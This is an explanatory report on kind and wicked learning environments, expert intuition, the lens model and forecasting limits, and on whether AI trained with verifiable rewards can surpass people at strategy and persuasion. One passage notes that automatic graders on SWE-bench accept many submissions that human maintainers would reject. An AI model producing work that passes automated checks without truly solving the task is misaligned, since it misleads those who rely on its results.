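# Kind and wicked learning environments as a limit on human and machine expertise

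## The question and the terms it uses

Experience makes people better at some tasks but only more confident at others. Psychologists who study expertise trace much of the difference to the learning environment, meaning the cues, outcomes and feedback from which someone learns a task. The decision researcher Robin Hogarth called an environment "kind" if people learn the right lessons from it and "wicked" if they do not. A similar question has since come up about artificial intelligence, which has made its largest gains on tasks where a computer can score every attempt. People disagree about what that implies for tasks that a computer cannot score.

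### The argument from verifier dependence

A verifier is a procedure that automatically scores an attempt at a task, such as a proof checker, a software test suite or the rules of a game. To train a model by reward, developers have it make many attempts at a task and use a verifier to score each one. Training then adjusts the model's internal numbers to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely.

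The most lopsided early results came from games. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned the board game Go by playing against itself, using a neural network to suggest moves and a search through likely continuations to test them. It then won 100 games out of 100 against the earlier version that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol (Mind Matters, 2021). Developers began training language models on rewards of this sort later, mostly in mathematics and code. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, described training on verifiable rewards as the major new stage of 2025, in a review that Willison (2025) excerpts.

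From this record some people draw a prediction:

1. Systems that combine learning with search became superhuman where a simulator or a verifier scored every attempt.
2. Strategy and persuasion in the real world have neither.
3. So AI will not become superhuman at strategy or persuasion.

The first line of the argument is a historical claim, but the conclusion needs a stronger one. It needs verifier dependence, the claim that a system gains great skill *only* on tasks for which a verifier or an accurate simulator exists.

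Writers who come close to saying that machines cannot learn unverifiable tasks mostly stop short of that claim. Karpathy, in *Verifiability*, says a machine can practise a task if it can start over, make a great many attempts, and have each one rewarded automatically. A verifier supplies only the reward. A simulator usually provides the fresh starts and the many attempts, though in chess the rules serve as both verifier and simulator. Karpathy lists "strategic" tasks among those that lag, but says they could still improve through generalisation from other training or through imitation, which he calls the weaker means. Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, proposes that a task is easier to train for in proportion to how easily someone can verify it. Taken literally, this makes unverifiable tasks slow to train for, but not impossible.

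Reed (2026) argues in *The Goodhart Singularity* that nobody gets good at most things without practice, and that AI companies have no practice material for most things. They have writing *about* politics or negotiation, but training on that is a bit like training a chess program on match commentary. Reed writes that "There is no Github for closing a Series B", referring to the site where programmers keep their code and a round of start-up funding. Reed thinks simulation can't supply the missing data either, because the data are real people's responses, which don't exist until somebody makes the offer or runs the campaign. Reed still expects superhuman systems to emerge eventually, through years of use in the economy, but is sceptical that a laboratory could get there alone.

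Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman made an earlier case in *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over*, written in the days of GPT-3. AlphaZero, AlphaGo Zero's successor, could return to a position and try a different move, and they point out that the real world offers no such reset. But most of their scepticism about AI strategists comes from their view that the world is too chaotic for elaborate long-range plans to succeed, whoever makes them. That is a claim about the task, so it would still apply even with a perfect training method.

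This report discusses strategy and persuasion together because they overlap in practice. The essay *Not all capabilities will be created equal* defines real-world strategic action as the skills of the best chief executives, military officers and statesmen, which include predicting what people will do and persuading them. The essay is concerned with risk, and it distinguishes an AI system that is better at all these skills than the best human groups from one that is merely better at Go.

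### The reply, and where it can lead

Human strategists and persuaders also lacked a verifier, meaning a reliable way to check whether a choice was right. A general cannot refight last year's campaign with the other plan, and a negotiator who settles at ten million never learns whether the other side would have paid twelve. If people became skilled anyway, a verifier was not necessary. If missing feedback held them back, it also reduced the skill a machine needs to be "superhuman", which only means better than people.

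This seems right as an objection to verifier dependence, but it is compatible with three quite different conclusions about what AI will do.

Human skill at these tasks may be low and therefore easy to surpass. If so, a machine could outperform people by being less erratic, without being a brilliant strategist. *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (2016) comes closest to working out this argument. It grants that prediction has real limits but points out that their existence doesn't show how close people are to them.

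The task may also leave little room for anyone's skill. Irreducible error is the error that remains for the best possible predictor with the information available. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that this error is high in forecasting and persuasion, and that trained people are already near the limit. Barak and Edelman reach a similar conclusion about strategy. If they are right, AI will not far outperform trained people at these tasks, but for reasons unrelated to verifiers.

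It is hard to tell from the human record alone whether experts have set a low bar that others could beat or reached a low ceiling on how well anyone can do. Experts who do no better than amateurs year after year fit both. A 2026 reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, *ai is not normal technology*, argues that people with limited understanding cannot judge how random the world is. The useful evidence is whether any person, team, formula or model does clearly better on the same questions.

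People may still learn by some means that machines lack. If so, part of the original argument holds, because the absence of a verifier hurts the machine more than the person. Khire (2026), in *Notes on Dwarkesh-Karpathy*, paraphrases Karpathy as holding roughly this view. On Karpathy's account, people acquire intelligent skills through something more reflective and deliberate than reinforcement, whereas reinforcement learning updates the model on every step of an attempt, even the wrong ones. It is unclear how long such a difference would last. *Escaping the Verifier* trains a model on expert examples without an answer checker, by having it play both a writer who imitates the expert and a judge who compares the two answers, and tests it on arithmetic puzzles, advanced mathematics and poetry. The first two have checkable answers anyway, so these tests are far from showing that the method would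 work for diplomacy.

### What Kahneman and Klein agreed on

Psychologists had been arguing over the human half of this question for decades before anyone asked it about machines. In 2009 Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, who came from opposite camps, published *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* after several years of trying to find out where they disagreed. They report that they agreed on most of the substance.

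Klein's camp, naturalistic decision making, studies experienced people at work and tends to admire them. In the 1980s Klein and two colleagues set out to learn how the commanders of firefighting companies choose a course of action with no time to weigh alternatives. They found that commanders usually thought of only one option, not the two they had expected them to compare. A commander would recognise the kind of fire, and this brought a plausible action to mind. He then imagined carrying it out. If it seemed to work, he gave the order. If it had a flaw, he tried to repair it, and he moved on to the next most plausible action only if the repair failed. Klein calls this a recognition-primed decision.

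Other researchers in the same tradition interviewed nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit who could spot a dangerous infection before the blood test came back positive. At first the nurses could not say how they did it. The interviewers took them through particular cases in detail and drew up a list of the cues they relied on. Some of these cues had not appeared in the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. Nurses at a second hospital confirmed the findings, and the list became the basis for a training course.

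Researchers in Kahneman's tradition, heuristics and biases, study the errors of professionals, beginning with clinicians whose predictions simple formulas could outperform. Kahneman made a formative error himself as a young psychologist in the Israeli army, where he assessed candidates for officer training from field tests and an interview. Each time, he felt strongly that he knew the person and how the candidate would perform, but statistics from the officer school showed that his assessments had predicted almost nothing. The feeling stayed as strong even after he learned this. In 1969, he and Amos Tversky asked methodologists and statisticians, including two who had written statistics textbooks, how large a sample various studies needed. The experts relied on intuition, chose badly and broke rules they certainly knew.

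The two camps also judge expertise by different standards, which matters when asking whether machines can surpass people. Fire companies keep no performance rankings, so Klein's field mostly counts as experts those whom colleagues recognise as the best. Kahneman's field compares a professional with a model that makes the best use of the same information. Someone can easily meet the first standard and fail the second. The fire commanders' record therefore shows that they are far better than beginners, but not how much better a machine could be.

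Herbert Simon's account of intuition brought the two men together. Simon had studied chess masters with William Chase and estimated that a master can recognise 50,000 to 100,000 patterns on sight. In his account, a cue in the situation brings stored information to mind, and that information contains the answer. "Intuition is nothing more and nothing less than recognition," he wrote. On this view, a nurse sees that a baby is ill in the same way that anyone sees that a friend is tired.

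If intuition is recognition, two conditions follow. There must be something to recognise, and the person must have had the chance to learn it.

Kahneman and Klein use "validity" to mean how reliably the available cues predict outcomes, including the outcomes of possible actions. There are very probably signs that a burning building is about to collapse, but there is probably no public information that predicts a share price, since traders would already have acted on it. An environment can be highly valid and still uncertain, as poker is, because the better bet wins more often over time despite the luck involved. Kahneman and Klein put warfare in the same group, which is in tension with any blanket claim that strategy is unlearnable, although they also judge long-term political forecasting to be close to hopeless.

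The opportunity to learn means long practice with quick, unambiguous feedback. A veteran firefighter may lack it for a particular fire, such as one in a skyscraper with unexpected damage to its heat shielding, even though the physics is regular. Kahneman and Klein add, almost in passing, that an experienced commander has probably imagined many more fires than he has attended, over years of thinking and talking about the work. If he learned anything from those imagined fires, which no verifier scored, then people can learn in a way that the simplest account of practice and reward leaves out.

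Both conditions concern skilled intuition, which is fast judgment that is accurate because the judge recognises patterns learned from experience. Slow analysis can also produce good answers, and Kahneman and Klein accept that a formula can make some use of regularities too weak for intuition. So whether people can develop skilled intuition for a task does not settle whether a machine can do it well. A machine can do no better than a person when the cues carry no information, but its opportunities to learn may be far better or far worse than a person's.

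### Kind, wicked and merely difficult

Hogarth (2001) called a learning environment kind when feedback is accurate, plentiful and directly connects outcomes to the right actions or judgments, and wicked when feedback is poor, misleading or missing. The stock example of a wicked environment is a doctor who predicted that patients would develop typhoid and unknowingly infected them himself. Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer (2015), in *The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments*, add a second requirement. People gather experience in a learning setting and use it in a target setting, and the environment is kind only if the two settings match apart from random noise. For example, a hiring test that worked for years can mislead a manager who hasn't noticed that the applicant pool has changed.

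The addition matters for machines because a verifier provides quick, plentiful scores in the learning setting but guarantees nothing outside it. Reed notes that human maintainers would reject almost half of the submissions that automatic graders accept on SWE-bench, a widely used programming test.

Kahneman and Klein use "wicked" more narrowly, for environments with misleading feedback, and treat missing feedback as a lack of opportunity to learn. The broader usage, which includes missing feedback, suits a comparison with AI better because the usual complaint about strategy is that people never find out whether a decision was right.

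A kind environment can also be unpredictable. A fair roulette wheel gives instant, accurate and unlimited feedback, and its odds stay the same. That makes it a perfectly kind environment, but nobody improves at predicting the spins because there is nothing to learn beyond the odds.

A learning environment can be difficult without being wicked. Chess is very difficult: strong players need about a decade of serious play, and there are far too many possible continuations for anyone to work through. But the rules stay fixed, both players see every piece, and each game ends in an indisputable result. Players can therefore improve with practice, and machines can practise more. Stafford's *Superhuman intelligence already exists* gives the highest human rating ever as 2882 and the best engines' as above 3600. Under the standard rating formula, a player rated 700 points below an opponent would score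 about two points in a hundred games, though the comparison is rough because engines and people seldom play each other in rated events. Practice in a wicked environment does not produce this kind of improvement. A negotiator who always settles too early will see a thousand agreements signed without any evidence of the mistake.

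## How predictable the task is

In 1992 the psychologist James Shanteau sorted occupations by whether research had found expertise in them. Livestock judges, test pilots, astronomers and insurance analysts did well. Stockbrokers, court judges, college admissions officers and intelligence analysts did poorly, even with long experience. In summarising his review, Kahneman and Klein list predictable outcomes, ample experience and good feedback among the features of the tasks experts did well. Nurses, physicians and auditors appeared on both lists. Predictability depends on the task, and one job can include both predictable and unpredictable tasks. An auditor can be expert at checking accounts receivable and much worse at detecting fraud, just as weather forecasters predict ordinary temperature and rain better than hail.

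A task's predictability also affects how much anyone can learn from feedback. Larrick and Feiler point out in *Expertise in Decision Making* (2015) that experience gives accurate feedback only if the task is predictable. If a sound hiring decision works out 60% of the time and an unsound one 40%, a manager who promptly finds out how every hire turned out still learns little from any one of them, because two in five sound decisions look like mistakes.

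### The lens model equation

Psychologists measure predictability with the lens model, which goes back to Egon Brunswik in the 1950s. In this model, a judge cannot see the outcome in advance and must infer it from cues. For example, an admissions tutor might predict applicants' university grades from an entrance test, school marks and an interview rating. A statistician can use the tutor's past cases to fit two linear formulas, which multiply each of these three cues by a fixed weight and add up the results. One formula predicts the grades the students later got, and the other predicts the tutor's predictions.

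In 1964 Ledyard Tucker showed how the tutor's accuracy depends on these two formulas. Karelaia and Hogarth (2007), in *Determinants of linear judgment*, write the relationship as:

r = G · Rₑ · Rₛ + C · √(1 − Rₑ²) · √(1 − Rₛ²)

All five quantities are correlations. A correlation is 1 when two sets of numbers, plotted against each other, fall exactly on a rising straight line, and 0 when they have no linear relationship.

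- **r**, achievement, is the correlation between the tutor's predictions and the actual grades.
- **Rₑ**, environmental predictability, is the correlation between the actual grades and the output of the best linear formula for predicting them.
- **Rₛ**, consistency, is the correlation between the tutor's predictions and the formula fitted to those predictions. It drops if the tutor rates similar applicants differently on different days.
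- **G**, matching, is the correlation between the outputs of the two formulas. It is high if the tutor weights the cues roughly as they deserve.
- **C** is the correlation between what the two formulas leave unexplained. It is positive if the tutor picks up something real that the formulas miss, such as a telling remark in a reference letter.

Rₑ measures only the part of Kahneman and Klein's "validity" that a particular list of cues can supply.

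If C is zero, the second half of the equation disappears and accuracy is just the product of matching, predictability and consistency. With Rₑ at 0.6 and G at 0.9, the results are:

| Who or what predicts | Calculation | Correlation with the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| The tutor, with consistency of 0.7 | 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.7 | 0.38 |
| A perfectly consistent copy of the tutor | 0.9 × 0.6 × 1 | 0.54 |
| The best linear formula | 0.6 | 0.60 |

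The tutor falls 0.22 short of the best formula. Wrong weights account for 0.06 of that and inconsistency for the other 0.16, so most of the shortfall would disappear if the tutor applied the same wrong weights every time.

A real tutor might close some of the gap by noticing things the formulas leave out. In this example, C would have to be about 0.28 for the tutor to match the consistent copy, and 0.39 to match the best formula. Both values are well above the averages in the studies that Karelaia and Hogarth collected, which were 0.05 overall and 0.17 for expert judges.

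Rₑ limits how well those cues can predict the outcome when combined linearly, but other methods or cues may do better. If a drug works at a moderate dose and fails at low and high ones, a straight-line formula based on dose may predict almost nothing, even though dose determines whether the drug works. A method that can fit a curve would do far better with the same data. Irreducible error also depends on which cues people have thought to measure. If students with long hours of paid work tend to get lower grades, asking about jobs would make grades more predictable.

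### Where formulas beat people

In 1954, Paul Meehl published the founding review of studies comparing expert judgment with statistical formulas. He covered about 20 studies, mostly of clinical psychologists, with outcomes that ranged from academic success to violence. According to Kahneman and Klein, the formulas were more accurate in almost every case, even though they used only part of the information that the clinicians had. Meehl thought this was partly because clinicians neglected base rates, meaning how common an outcome is among people in general.

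Lewis Goldberg isolated a different cause in 1970. He asked 29 clinicians to judge from the personality test profiles of 861 patients whether each patient was psychotic or neurotic. The patients' actual diagnoses came from other sources. For each clinician, he fitted a formula that predicted the clinician's judgments from the test's 11 scales. On new cases, the formulas were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they copied. Kahneman and Klein think the only plausible explanation is that human judgments are noisy enough to seriously reduce their accuracy.

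This result matters for verifier dependence because Goldberg fitted the copies to the clinicians' opinions, not to the diagnoses. Imitation alone, with no reward for being right, produced copies that outperformed the clinicians. But the gain is limited, because each copy keeps its original's mistaken weights, and nobody can correct those without other information about what the weights should be.

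The broadest comparison in Kahneman and Klein's article comes from William Grove and four colleagues, who in 2000 reviewed 136 studies that compared clinical judgment with formulas, mostly in psychology and medicine. Formulas did better in 63 studies, clinicians did better in 8, and 65 showed no difference. Formulas had the largest advantage in predicting outcomes such as college performance, job turnover, suicide attempts and throat infections.

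The formulas won far more often than the clinicians, but nearly half the studies were ties. A tie is useful to a hospital that wants a cheap and consistent procedure, but it is weak evidence that machines can far outperform people. Even where the formulas won, they were often wrong, though less often than the clinicians.

Kahneman and Klein give two reasons why the formulas succeed where cues are weak. Statistical analysis is more likely than clinicians to detect a weak regularity, and a formula then applies it the same way every time. They doubt that clinicians often overlook strong cues, because people with enough practice and quick feedback usually find them. They say that no study in Meehl's tradition showed clinicians missing a highly valid cue that the formula used.

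Their own article includes an example that doesn't fit this view of human learning well. Baseball scouts and managers had ample opportunity to learn which players would succeed, yet they often ignored important variables and gave too much weight to how a player looked. Practice on a reasonably predictable task evidently doesn't guarantee that people will learn what predicts the outcome.

Lending is a more typical example. Few borrowers default, so it is hard to predict which ones will, and algorithms have largely replaced loan officers in deciding on personal loans. Kahneman and Klein judge the result fairer, faster and cheaper. They also expect machines to outperform people at the opposite extreme, where a task is so predictable that the main risk is a lapse of attention, as with the automatic trains at airports.

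### How far people fall short of the cues

For an earlier version of *Determinants of linear judgment* (2008), Karelaia and Hogarth gathered lens model statistics for 259 task environments from 78 papers, with an average of 19 judges per environment making 88 judgments each. People's judgments correlated with outcomes at 0.55 on average. Linear models of the same people's judgments would have reached 0.64, and average environmental predictability was 0.79. The published article has a slightly different sample of 249 environments.

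The gap between 0.55 and 0.79 suggests that people generally fall well short of even the best linear use of the cues. Some of the gap may be an artefact, because the formulas were tested on the same cases used to fit them, which inflates their figures. About four in five of the environments were also laboratory tasks, often with few cues. Matching between judges and environment fell from 0.88 in tasks with three cues or fewer to 0.71 in tasks with more. Real problems usually have many more than three cues, so the laboratory average may understate the advantage of a method that can weight hundreds of them.

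Experts in this collection were no better than novices at weighting cues. After allowing for differences between the tasks, Karelaia and Hogarth found that experts were more consistent, but not by enough to raise their overall accuracy. In tasks with more than three cues, judges did better when they inferred the cue values themselves (0.62) than when the experimenter supplied them (0.46). Karelaia and Hogarth suspect that the judges who inferred the values used information missing from the researchers' formulas. Fire commanders and negotiators nearly always have to find the cues for themselves.

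Karelaia and Hogarth found that formulas that copy judges improved on the judges by more in predictable environments. This seems to contradict Kahneman and Klein's claim that formulas have their clearest advantage where predictability is low.

The equation explains much of this. With C at zero, the copy's advantage is G · Rₑ · (1 − Rₛ), which grows with Rₑ if consistency stays the same. For the admissions tutor, the advantage would be 0.08 if Rₑ were 0.3, and 0.24 if it were 0.9. In both cases the copy would be 43% better than the tutor. In the field studies, however, judges were less consistent where the environment was less predictable, so a formula's relative advantage should be larger there. Kahneman and Klein were also considering formulas fitted to real outcomes, which can pick up weak cues that a copy of a human judge would miss.

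Both findings can therefore be true. On a task where little can be predicted, a machine may outperform people by a large percentage yet predict only slightly better in absolute terms.

It is unclear how far this applies to world affairs. Kahneman and Klein say a formula needs, among other things, a trustworthy set of variables, a measurable outcome, a set of similar cases, and conditions that won't soon change. In *Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting*, Mellers, McCoy and Tetlock say geopolitics is poorly suited to algorithms because its data are hard to quantify and it is often unclear which past events are comparable. A bank has thousands of old loans to learn from, but a foreign ministry that wants to know whether a particular government will fall may have a dozen loose precedents, and its officials may disagree about whether half of them are comparable.

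### Whether machine learning raises the ceiling

The formulas in Meehl's review combined a few cues in simple ways. If that simplicity limited their accuracy, modern machine learning should do much better, because it can search thousands of variables for nonlinear relationships and interactions that no clinician would think of.

Matthew Salganik and colleagues (2020) tested how well life outcomes can be predicted in *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration*. They used a study that had followed several thousand American children from birth, many of them with unmarried parents. Their contest, the Fragile Families Challenge, gave researchers 12,942 variables on 4,242 families, collected up to the time the child was nine. Teams had to predict six outcomes at age 15: the child's school grades, the child's perseverance or "grit", material hardship, eviction,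 whether the main caregiver had lost a job, and whether the caregiver had taken part in job training. Organisers released the outcomes for half the families so that teams could train their models, and held back the rest for scoring.

In all, 160 teams built models, and the best were not very accurate. They accounted for about 20% of the variation in grades and material hardship (a correlation of roughly 0.45) and only about 5% of the variation in the other outcomes. A simple regression with four variables did nearly as well. It used the mother's race or ethnicity, education and marital status when the child was born, plus the same outcome, or a closely related one, measured at age nine. The choice of technique made little difference, and different models tended to make their largest errors on the same families.

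The contest had a verifier, since a computer could score every submission against what had really happened. It also had skilled competitors and rich data, but none of this produced great skill, much as unlimited feedback doesn't help anyone predict a roulette wheel. A verifier is therefore not sufficient for skill, whether or not it is necessary.

Besides chance in the children's lives, the small training set could explain the poor predictions. About 2,100 families is a small number for learning how nearly 13,000 variables relate to the outcomes. In *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, Ian Lundberg and colleagues (2024) formally separate irreducible error from learning error, which arises because a limited set of examples doesn't reveal the best rule. They also interviewed 40 families from the study to find out what the data had left out. They conclude that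 people should expect unpredictability in many tasks of this kind, even with complex algorithms and large datasets.

Larger datasets have improved some predictions, however. *Using sequences of life-events to predict human lives* (Germans Savcisens and colleagues, 2024) describes a model trained on Danish national registers, which record events such as diagnoses, jobs and changes of income for millions of people. The model predicted early death considerably better than existing methods did. Medical records often show causes of death in advance, so this result doesn't imply that the same approach would improve predictions of eviction or school grades. But it does make it risky to treat the best score on one dataset as a measure of how predictable human lives are in general.

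### Whether people are already near the limit

In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that chess gives people the wrong idea about what AI can do elsewhere. They say machines dominate chess because people calculate slowly, and that most real work doesn't require fast calculation. They think AI can "blow past human performance" on few real-world tasks. On many others, they believe irreducible error is high and "human performance is essentially near that limit".

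They predict that AI will do no more than slightly better than trained people at forecasting elections and other geopolitical events, above all when those people work in teams and have simple software to help them. They expect the same of attempts to persuade people to act against their own interests.

Both predictions are narrower than they may sound. A model that forecasts better than the average voter would not refute the first, and a model that changes people's opinions without harming their interests would not refute the second. Narayanan and Kapoor also admit that the wording needs care, and they are unsure how much to allow for "minor human limitations", such as poor calibration in forecasters or limited patience in persuaders.

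That allowance could decide whether the prediction has failed. In the admissions tutor example, inconsistency accounted for nearly three-quarters of the gap between the tutor and the best formula, and someone could also call inconsistency a minor limitation. If a machine wins by being consistent, it is hard to say whether the prediction was wrong. The reference to teams helps, because averaging several people's judgments removes much of their individual noise. A machine would probably need better weights or better information to clearly beat a good team.

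The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* is a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor from a group that expects much faster progress. It accepts that some error is irreducible but argues that there is no reason to place the limit at the human level. It also questions whether there is such a level, since the best performer in a city of a million will usually outdo the best in a village of a hundred. It argues that if Narayanan and Kapoor had made the same prediction in 1980, they would have set the limit at professional pundits. In 2010 they would have set it at individual "superforecasters", people with exceptional records in forecasting, and by 2020 at teams of superforecasters without tools.

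The fact that records keep being broken is a good argument against treating the current record as a limit. It is less useful for estimating how much room is left, because performance that is slowly approaching a ceiling also keeps breaking records. The AI Futures Project concedes that forecasting is a well-chosen example and that there may not be much left to gain.

*ai is not normal technology* describes a plateau that did break. Accuracy at predicting protein structures had stalled at about 40% until DeepMind's AlphaFold raised it to about 90%. Speed of calculation was not the obstacle, so the example counts against Narayanan and Kapoor's explanation of why machines win. However, the earlier scores mostly came from other computer programs, not from people working by judgment. AlphaFold also learned from a large public collection of structures that laboratories had already determined. The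 example shows that accuracy can stall for a long time far below what is achievable, but forecasters of rare political events lack a comparable supply of known answers to learn from.

Kahneman and Klein reason in the opposite direction. When the psychologist Philip Tetlock found that political experts did no better than newspaper readers at long-range forecasts, they blamed the environment and called the task "simply impossible". They ask what the twentieth century would have been like if the fertilised eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been female. It would surely have been different, but nobody could say how. The thought experiment is persuasive about forecasts that span generations, but it has much less bearing on who will win an election next month.

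Comparing forecasting methods gives a better idea of how accurate forecasts can get. Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* examines an argument by Daniel Reeves, who co-wrote a 2010 study comparing prediction markets, in which people bet on outcomes, with simple statistical models. The markets' typical error was only 3% lower than the models' for sports results and 6% lower for film takings. If thousands of people with money at stake barely improve on a simple model, the model may already capture most of what anyone could know in advance.

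Astral Codex Ten replies that small percentages can hide sizeable gains. In the sports data, adding the teams' win-loss records to a model based only on which side was at home reduced the error by 0.8 points. The market reduced it by another 0.4, half as much as the records had. Leagues also keep games uncertain by using salary caps and drafts to stop any team from becoming too strong. Reeves and his co-authors had anticipated this objection and looked separately at American football games between winning and losing teams. The markets' lead was small there too, with errors of 13.0 and 13.2 against 13.5 for the win-loss model.

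Geopolitical questions seem to leave more room to improve on blind guessing than sports do. Professional forecasters on the site Metaculus beat blind guessing by about three times as much as the markets did in the sports study, measured by squared error in both cases. Part of the reason is that some political questions are easy. The best team in a league may lose to the worst one time in ten, whereas the chance that the United States will bomb Canada next month is far lower. A forecaster can do much better than blind guessing on such questions without any special insight, so the comparison reflects the mix of questions more than how close people are to the limit of predictability on hard ones.

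Astral Codex Ten gives about a 70% chance that AI will go well beyond the best human forecasters. On its scale, an average person scores 0, professional superforecasters 35, the world's best team 40 to 50, and a perfect forecaster about 100. Three analogies give rough estimates of where the maximum might lie. AI would reach 56 if it improved on the best people by as much as prediction markets improved on simple models, and 65 if it improved on them by as much as the best team improved on ordinary superforecasters. An analogy with chess programs' lead over grandmasters gives 85.

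To show what these scores would mean, the essay uses the example of an event that will happen but that a market of skilled forecasters puts at 50%. On average, the three hypothetical machines would put it at 54%, 56% and 62%. Much of this is napkin arithmetic, as the essay acknowledges, and each figure is based on an assumed value for the gain it is meant to estimate. The figures still illustrate how a machine could be clearly superhuman at forecasting and yet move the odds by only a few points on a typical question.

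Such an average also combines questions with very different limits on how well they can be predicted. Astral Codex Ten suggests that whether AI will take most human jobs by 2050 may involve almost no chance, since someone who understood both AI and economics well enough could work out the answer. The result of a football match between evenly matched teams depends almost entirely on chance.

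## How fast, accurate and plentiful the feedback is

People learn little from even a highly predictable task if they seldom find out how their judgments turned out. But it is hard to tell from a list of occupations how much feedback matters by itself, because predictable tasks also tend to have good feedback.

Shanteau (1992), in *Competence in experts*, set out to explain why two groups of researchers had reached opposite views of experts. Decision researchers, who found experts error-prone, had mostly studied people who judge behaviour, such as clinical psychologists. Cognitive scientists, who found experts highly competent, had concentrated on subjects that stay put, such as physics. Shanteau thought both groups were right about the tasks they had looked at, and he listed the features that set those tasks apart:

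| | Experts did well | Experts did poorly |
|---|---|---|
| Occupations | Livestock judges, soil judges, grain inspectors, photo interpreters, test pilots, astronomers, physicists, mathematicians, chess masters, accountants, insurance analysts | Stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, psychiatrists, college admissions officers, court judges, personnel selectors, intelligence analysts |
| What they judge | Things, which stay the same | Behaviour, which changes |
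| Agreement about what they are looking at | Experts agree | Experts disagree |
| Predictability | Higher | Lower |
| Repetition | Similar tasks recur | Each task is unique |
| Feedback | Available | Unavailable |
| Analysis | Objective methods exist, and the problem splits into parts | Only subjective analysis, and the problem doesn't split |
| Decision aids | Common | Rare |
| Errors | People expect some | People expect few |

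The result in the last row is the opposite of what one might expect, possibly because people who expect some mistakes look for them, while people who expect hardly any don't keep count.

A psychiatrist's work seems to have nearly every feature in the right-hand column, so the table can't show whether better feedback alone would help. A better test would be to give good feedback to people in one of those occupations and see whether they improve. Something close to that has happened in psychotherapy.

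### Therapists who could see their results

*Do Psychotherapists Improve With Time and Experience?* (Goldberg, Rousmaniere and colleagues, 2016) examined 18 years of records from the counselling centre of a large American university. Before every session, patients filled in a 45-item questionnaire about their symptoms, relationships and how they were coping with work or study. Their therapists could look at the scores at any time. The analysis covered 170 therapists and 6,591 patients who had started with scores in the clinical range and attended at least three sessions. Patients mostly saw whichever therapist had a free slot, so the more experienced therapists weren't simply getting the hardest cases.

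Patients improved by 0.94 standard deviations on average, about as much as in clinical trials. But the average improvement fell by 0.012 standard deviations for each year of a therapist's experience, which Goldberg and colleagues translate into one fewer success for every 148 patients. At that rate, a therapist would lose about an eighth of the average benefit over a decade. The decline remained after allowing for the severity of patients' illness, their length of stay, the therapist's caseload and the therapist's experience before joining the centre. However, 67 of the 170 therapists had results that improved over time.

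The decline is too small to matter much, and it comes from a single centre, where half the therapists contributed less than about two and a half years of data. Germer and colleagues repeated the study in 2022 and found largely no association between experience and outcome, according to FORRT's *Do psychotherapists improve with time and experience?*, an entry in a register of replications. In both studies, therapists on average didn't improve, even though those in the first study had prompt, regular, numerical feedback.

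Therapists could see from the scores how their patients were doing but not why. A student may feel better because of something the therapist said, or because exams are over. Suppose one way of opening a course of therapy produces 0.1 more improvement than another, on the scale where the average benefit is 0.94. Patients' results in this study had a standard deviation of 1.10. By the usual sample-size formula, a therapist would have to treat about 1,900 patients each way to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The average therapist in the data saw 39 patients, and the busiest saw 360.

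Together, however, the therapists saw 6,591 patients. That would have been enough for the comparison if they had used each opening on half the patients and recorded which one they used. Feedback that is far too sparse for any one person can therefore be enough for a formula or a model that learns from everybody's cases. But therapists choose methods to suit the patient, so such a model would still have to separate the effect of the method from the effect of the kind of person who receives it.

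In the Society of Clinical Psychology's *Do psychotherapists improve with time and experience?*, Goldberg and two co-authors describe a second agency, where therapists improved by a small but statistically significant amount. This agency also tracked its clients' scores, but it reviewed them routinely in supervision. Every two weeks, staff could meet an outside consultant to discuss clients who weren't progressing and choose particular skills to practise. Because this was a single agency with no comparison group, something else could have caused the improvement. Still, the result fits the idea that the first group lacked a way of working out what to change.

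Patients at the university centre did become slightly less likely to quit after one or two sessions as their therapists gained experience, with the odds falling by about 2% per year. Therapists can easily notice when a patient doesn't come back, which may be why this skill improved when the other didn't. The evidence is thin, though, because the trend was no longer clearly significant when the researchers measured experience by the number of patients seen.

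### How training on verifiable rewards works

A therapist can't return to the first session and try a different opening. Training on verifiable rewards gets round this by having a model attempt the same problem many times from the same starting point. One common version works like this:

1. The model receives a problem and writes several separate attempts at it. It chooses its words partly at random, so the attempts differ.
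2. A verifier scores each attempt, for example 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure.
3. The training program subtracts the group's average from each score and divides the result by the group's standard deviation.
4. It then adjusts the model's internal numbers. Every word of an attempt with a positive standardised score becomes more likely, and every word of an attempt with a negative one becomes less likely, in proportion to the score.
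5. The slightly altered model goes on to the next problem.

If 2 of 8 attempts pass, the average score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Each pass gets a standardised score of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433, or +1.73, and each failure gets (0 − 0.25) / 0.433, or −0.58. The two passes together therefore count for as much as the six failures. A success counts for more when it is rarer. If only one attempt passes, it gets +2.65 and the seven failures get −0.38 each.

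If all eight attempts pass or all eight fail, every score equals the average, so the scores give the program no basis for favoring one attempt over another, and the model learns nothing. A task can therefore be useless for training even with a perfect verifier.

Barber and Denain, writing for the research group Epoch AI, gathered the views of 18 people at companies that build or use training tasks. Several wanted the model to pass a task at least 2–3% of the time, or at least once in 64 or 128 attempts. At a true pass rate of 2%, the chance of at least one success is only 15% in 8 attempts, compared with 73% in 64 and 92% in 128. Developers may drop a task once the model passes it about 70% of the time. Tasks that the model never passes at first can become usable after it has learned from easier ones.

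Epoch AI's *Open Problems* shows that a solution can be much easier to check than to find. It collects mathematical problems that nobody had solved when Epoch AI chose them, but whose proposed solutions a program can test. One is to find a grid of 668 rows and 668 columns, filled with +1s and −1s, in which any two rows agree in exactly half their columns. A computer can check a proposed grid almost instantly. But a model that always fails scores zero every time, unless someone devises a score for partial progress, such as the number of pairs of rows that meet the condition.

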